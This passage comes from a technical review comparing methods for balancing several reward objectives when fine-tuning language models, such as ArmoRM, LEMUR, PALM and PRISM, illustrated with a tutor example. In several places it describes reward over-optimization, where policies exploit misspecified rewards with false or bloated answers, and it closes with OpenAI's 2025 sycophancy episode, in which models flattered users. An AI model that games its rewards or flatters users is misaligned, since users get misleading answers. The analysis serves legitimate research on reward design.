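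Each round takes five training runs, so 5.2 rounds take about 26. That is practical in what Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ERFSL*, call a simulation-based benchmark. Neither paper fine-tuned a language model with the resulting rewards. At UPO's rate of about a day per run on eight processors, the same search would take almost four weeks.

ERFSL stops searching when the system meets the stated numerical targets, so those targets must reflect what the designer wants. Zero collisions is a good target, but an average reading level below grade 5 is a weaker one, because a tutor could meet it with false statements such as "Plants make food by magic". Rubrics written by language models don't need a number for each objective, but they have other gaps. ERFSL makes rewards faster to code and balance, but it doesn't correct rewards that measure the wrong thing.

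### Matching examples instead of tuning a weight

A teacher may have no idea how many points a word of brevity is worth, but she can show the developer an answer of the right length. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward on this idea, called Reward Calibration from Demonstrations. The policy no longer tries to score as high as possible. It tries to score the same as a demonstration:

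$$R(x,y) = -\sum_i s_i\left(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_d)\right)^2$$

Here y_d is the demonstration for prompt x, and sᵢ scales the terms so that they vary by similar amounts. The demonstration itself scores 0, the maximum, on every term. At least one response therefore always meets all the targets at once, and the relative weights matter much less than in an ordinary sum.

Rita and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 22,000 prompts. The demonstrations were summaries that annotators had preferred to an alternative. The two rewards were a preference model's score and the negative of the token count.

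| Summaries | Preference score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 |
| Model that imitated the demonstrations | 0.03 | 43.8 |
| Weighted sum of the rewards, tuned weight | 4.68 | 50.2 |
| Matching both rewards | 4.23 | 39.4 |
| Matching the preference score only | 4.17 | 138 |

Matching both rewards came very close to the demonstrations without any length weight to tune. The weighted sum scored about as well with a model judge, but only after a search over length weights, which selected 0.005. Imitation matched the demonstrations' length but not their quality.

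The model in the last row also had access to every demonstration. The demonstrations averaged 40 tokens, but the model wrote summaries more than three times as long because length wasn't one of its rewards. The training algorithm can use examples to set the level of each objective, but it doesn't learn from them what the objectives are.

For the tutor, matching would fix one fault in UPO's readability reward, which gave full marks to an answer at grade 1. If the teacher's explanation is at grade 5, an answer at grade 1 would lose as much reward as one at grade 9. A false answer at grade 5 would still match perfectly on readability, so the developer also needs a good correctness reward. The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, although Rita and colleagues suggest that strong models could write some of them. It also copies any bias in the demonstrations' scores. Where good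 examples exist, teachers can provide the kind of explanations they already write every day instead of having to decide how to weight the rewards.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed set of weights applies to every prompt, even though a question about bleach may need more weight on safety than a question about fractions. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM predicts ratings for 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small gating network uses the prompt to set a weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. The researchers trained this network on pairs of responses to find the weights that best predicted which response was preferred.

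Most of the ratings tended to be higher for longer responses. To stop the total from rewarding length, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings. They chose each multiple so that the adjusted rating was uncorrelated with the verbosity rating on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The ordinary reward model ArmoRM was built on scored 83.6. Compared with that model, ArmoRM gained 11.7 points on the hard chat comparisons and lost 2.5 on the ordinary ones. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the changing weights, because the main comparison has no version with the same 19 ratings and fixed weights. Doing well on RewardBench is also much easier than withstanding a policy that is training against the reward model.

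Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, did train policies with prompt-dependent weights. Their adapter, a small network, learns from the preferred response to each prompt. Several reward models score that response, and the scores themselves become the target weights:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how far the largest score dominates. The idea is that people prefer a response because it strikes the right balance for that prompt, so its scores should reveal the balance.

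The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with four reward models, for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They used GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of a reference model, and the results were good.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Four reward models, equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% |
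| Four reward models, weights set by the adapter | 47.3% | 63.5% |

The reasoning behind the adapter is less convincing, because a high score doesn't mean a quality mattered. Suppose the preferred answer to a fractions question scores 0.99 for safety, 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. With τ = 1, the target weights are 41%, 34% and 25%, so safety gets the most weight, even though nearly every answer to the question would be safe. The rejected answer may have been just as safe, but the formula doesn't use its scores. A decision analyst would compare the two answers' scores.

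The formula also depends on each reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary for a model trained on comparisons. If the developer adds 1 to every safety score, the ranking of responses by safety stays the same, but the target weight for safety in this example rises from 41% to 65%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues offer a theorem to support prompt-dependent weights, but as printed it doesn't establish their claim. It gives a lower bound on how far each policy falls short of the best one. This bound stays above zero with fixed weights but shrinks to zero with the adapter as the training data grow. A policy can still fall far short when the lower bound is zero, so the theorem would need an upper bound to show that the adapter works.

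Both methods take their priorities from preference data, whereas SAW takes them from the statistics of the rewards. Using preference data helps if the annotators want what the developer wants. A gating network trained on UPO's data, in which annotators preferred harder text, would probably learn to give readability little or no weight. That would correctly reflect the annotators' priorities, but the school's pupils still couldn't follow the tutor.

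### Learning each objective from a different teacher

Preference data can also replace the reward functions themselves. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each of several teachers who want different things. A teacher watches two short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. The algorithm then updates that teacher's reward model, recalculates the rewards for all stored behavior, and continues training. It produces a set of policies, six in the main experiments, each trained with different weights on the teachers.

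This suits objectives that need different expertise. A science teacher could compare the tutor's answers for correctness, and a primary-school teacher could compare them for readability. Neither would have to write a formula or judge the answers on the other's objective.

LEMUR was tested on simulated control tasks, not language: landing a spacecraft, making two creatures run, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. The teachers were programs that chose between clips according to hidden rewards, so that the researchers could measure how well the system had learned those rewards. In one of the running tasks, one teacher's reward was for speed and the other's was for saving energy. The main experiments on that task used 3,900 comparisons per teacher, but 260 were enough for adequate policies, and performance remained reasonable when 15% of the answers were wrong.

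Pooling the teachers' answers into a single reward model made almost no progress. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Adikari and colleagues score each teacher by the policy in the set that suits that teacher best. LEMUR can therefore use a different policy for each of the two teachers, while the pooled method has only one. PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also trains six policies, though it learns one reward model from everyone's answers. LEMUR's set covered clearly more of the possible trade-offs than PbMORL's in one of the four environments, and the difference was within the margin of error in the other three.

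The main version of LEMUR also receives each teacher's weights for the underlying measures, which people may find hard to provide. A version without these weights still learned reasonable compromises.

In a small test with human teachers, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, about one every nine seconds. One policy in the resulting set visibly balanced fast and calm movement. Comparing two explanations of photosynthesis would take longer. The researchers say a study with independent participants is still needed.

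LEMUR comes closer than the other methods to removing the need for a valid formula, because it needs only people who recognise good behavior when they see it. Somebody still has to name the objectives, since each human teacher worked from a short written instruction about what to prefer. Somebody also has to pick from the set, because LEMUR doesn't learn how to trade one teacher off against another. The learned reward models can be wrong too. Their rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for one of the running creatures but only 0.52 for the drawer.

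### Combining models after training

If the school can't say in advance how much correctness it would give up for readability, the developer can train one tutor for correctness and another for readability, then combine them. *Rewarded Soups* (2023) does this by taking a weighted average of the models' parameters. For example, the developer can weight the correctness tutor at 70% and the readability tutor at 30%. This produces a new model of the same size, and the developer can try other percentages without training again.

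*Preference Orchestrator* includes this method as a baseline. On summaries, with equal weights and a 7-billion-parameter model, the averaged model scored 0.65 for quality and −0.64 for faithfulness, while a model trained directly on the weighted sum scored 0.78 and −0.66. On an assistant task, the averaged model scored higher on helpfulness (0.93 against 0.76) and lower on harmlessness (−0.11 against 0.31). Averaging therefore seems to reduce performance little overall, although it can balance the objectives differently from what the weights suggest.

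Multi-Objective Decoding (2024) leaves the models separate and combines their probabilities whenever it generates a token. There is a neat reason to expect this to work. With a KL penalty, the best policy for reward i alone is proportional to π_ref exp(rᵢ/β). If the developer raises each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiplies them, then, because the weights add up to 1,

$$\prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\right)$$

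which is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum. Take the tutor's answers A (correct but unreadable), B (readable but wrong) and C (middling on both), with β = 0.1. A tutor trained only on correctness gives A more than 99% of the time, and one trained only on readability gives B more than 99% of the time. Combining them with equal weights gives 38%, 38% and 23%, the same shares as training on the equally weighted sum.

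The formula holds for whole responses, so combining probabilities one token at a time only approximates it. In practice, training also doesn't reach the exact best policy for each reward. The developer has to run every model at once, too. Averaging the models' parameters leaves only one model to run, but no comparable formula justifies it.

The example also shows that choosing the weights after training doesn't remove the faults of a weighted sum. The combined tutor reproduces that sum, so it still gives C less often than A or B. Changing the weights only moves the tutor among outcomes that a weighted sum can reach.

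### A small set of models

A school that can set any weight after training still has to choose one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, April 2026) proposes giving people a short list of models instead, guaranteed to contain a nearly optimal model for every possible set of weights.

The guarantee holds because each model's weighted score changes in a straight line as the weights change. The best achievable score at any weight is the highest of these lines, so between two weights it never rises above the straight line joining the best scores at those two.

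Of the two tutors from the start of this reference, A scores 90% on correctness and 40% on readability, and B scores 80% and 70%. If no possible tutor beats A on correctness or B on readability, then with a weight of 0.75 on correctness and 0.25 on readability, the best possible score is at most 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85. A and B both score 77.5 at these weights, so each is at most 7.5 points below the best. At any other weights, at least one of them is closer than that. Under this assumption, the developer knows without training a third tutor that one of these two is within 7.5 points of the best for every set of weights.

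If 7.5 points is too much, the developer can train a tutor at a weight of 0.75, where the guarantee is weakest. If that run finds nothing better than 77.5, the upper limits on both sides fall to the scores of A and B, so for any set of weights, either A or B is the best tutor.

The algorithm, PALM, works this way on a larger scale. It lays out a grid of weights and trains a new model only at points where the existing models can't yet be shown to be close enough. At the end, it removes the models that aren't needed. The table gives the largest set for each task.

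| Task | Rewards | Weights in the grid | Policies computed | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer, varied requests | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The first and last tasks used fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, and the other two used Multi-Objective Decoding with 7-billion-parameter models. PALM's sets generally came closer to the best scores than equally large sets with evenly spaced or random weights, though PALM computed more policies to find them. On the safety task, a question about killing rabbits for fun got almost the same answer with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as with all the weight on the second reward. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, which gave a different answer from those at either extreme.

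The formal guarantee says that for every set of weights w, the list contains a model whose score is at least (1 − ε) times the best score, minus δ. With d rewards, the number of models is at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

where μ and α are tolerances that the developer sets and that determine ε and δ. This is a very loose limit. With two rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows more than 550 models while promising only 80% of the best score, less δ. The experiments needed three or four models for two rewards, so the theorem is more useful as an explanation of why short lists exist than as a way to predict their length.

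The assumptions behind the list matter more than its size. The reward functions must be fixed, the preferences must be a weighted sum of the rewards, and the training method must find the best policy for each set of weights it tries. Kim and colleagues relax the last assumption by comparing with the best that the training method can achieve in practice and adding any shortfall to the error. They can't do the same for the first. If the readability reward gives full marks to "Plants make food by magic", the list will still contain a nearly optimal tutor for every weight on that reward, but the tutors trained with the most weight on readability may all be wrong about photosynthesis.

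Even so, a list gives the school a better chance of noticing, because a teacher can read answers from five tutors in an afternoon but can't learn anything useful from a weight of 0.3. Radiotherapy planners choose among finished plans in the same way. The approach requires about a dozen policies.

Having many objectives may be less of an obstacle than it seems. ArmoRM supplied 19 rewards for the HelpSteer task, and Kim and colleagues built their sets using four that overlapped little. The same sets did only moderately worse when tested on weightings of all 19.

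### Mixing policies instead of rewards

In PRISM (July 2026), Liang and colleagues also combine policies as they generate text, but train them together. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix, which the system adds to the prompt, selects among them. There is one policy for each reward and one extra, negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward. For each possible next token, PRISM adds up the weighted scores from the positive policies and subtracts the negative policy's:

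$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Training on failures changes only the negative policy's prefix, so the shared network learns from the positive policies alone.

In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the ideal mixture is the best policy for one combined reward, even though they present PRISM as an alternative to combining rewards. The combined reward is a weighted sum minus a penalty that grows when any single reward is low. This penalty distinguishes PRISM from Multi-Objective Decoding and can change which answer scores highest. If the penalty is 1 minus the lower of the two scores (simpler than PRISM's) and α₁, α₂ and γ are all 1, A and B each total 0 and C totals 0.35. With the KL coefficient at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the tutor gives C about 94% of the time.

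The experiments on science questions used rewards for correctness and layout. The overall score averages the share of answers with the right layout, the share that are correct, and the share that are both, over two test sets.

| Starting model | Best rival | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 63.3 | 71.3 as printed, 65.9 recalculated |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 68.7 | 69.3 |

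One of the averages behind the 71.3 doesn't match the three figures it should summarise. Recalculating it cuts PRISM's lead on that model from 8.0 points to 2.6. The large gain on the DeepSeek model is real but comes mostly from layout. On the harder test set, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right layout, against 28% for the best rival, while accuracy was 33% against 31%.

PRISM still requires the developer to choose some coefficients at the start, even if she changes them later, because the mixture generates the responses used in training. Computation grows with the number of policies, and three rewards require running four policies at every token. The negative policy also treats failures on different rewards alike. For the tutor, leaving out a layout tag and telling a child to mix bleach with another cleaner would each count as failing one reward, so the developer would have to distinguish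 them somewhere else.

### What people still have to supply

The methods differ most in what they ask of people and in who ends up setting the trade-off.

| Method | What people still supply | Who sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| ERFSL | a number to meet for each objective | whoever writes the numbers |
| Reward Calibration from Demonstrations | reward functions and example answers | whoever writes or picks the examples |
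| ArmoRM | ratings for each quality, and comparisons | the annotators |
| Preference Orchestrator | reward models and preferred answers | the annotators, and the scales of the reward models |
| LEMUR | comparisons from a teacher for each objective | whoever picks a policy from the set |
| Rewarded Soups, Multi-Objective Decoding, PRISM | finished reward functions | whoever sets the coefficients at the end |
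| PALM | finished reward functions | whoever picks a model from the list |

In principle, an algorithm might also discover the objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert answer that two options are incomparable, as well as that one is better or that they are equal. Most methods that learn from comparisons would discard an answer of "incomparable", but it can be informative. A teacher may refuse to choose between a correct explanation that no child could follow and a simple one that is wrong, and her refusal is evidence that two objectives conflict.

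Drago and colleagues still assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are. Finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of such answers is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. An approximate number might be good enough, but the dimensions would still be unnamed, and a person would have to look at examples to work out that one of them was readability.

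An objective that nobody has thought of is the hardest case. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. A list of models built from its existing rewards could have been nearly optimal for every weighting of those rewards, and every model on the list could still have flattered users. Postponing the trade-off would have helped only once people noticed the flattery. Then, if the reward based on user ratings had its own policy in the mixture, the company could have lowered that policy's coefficient without retraining.
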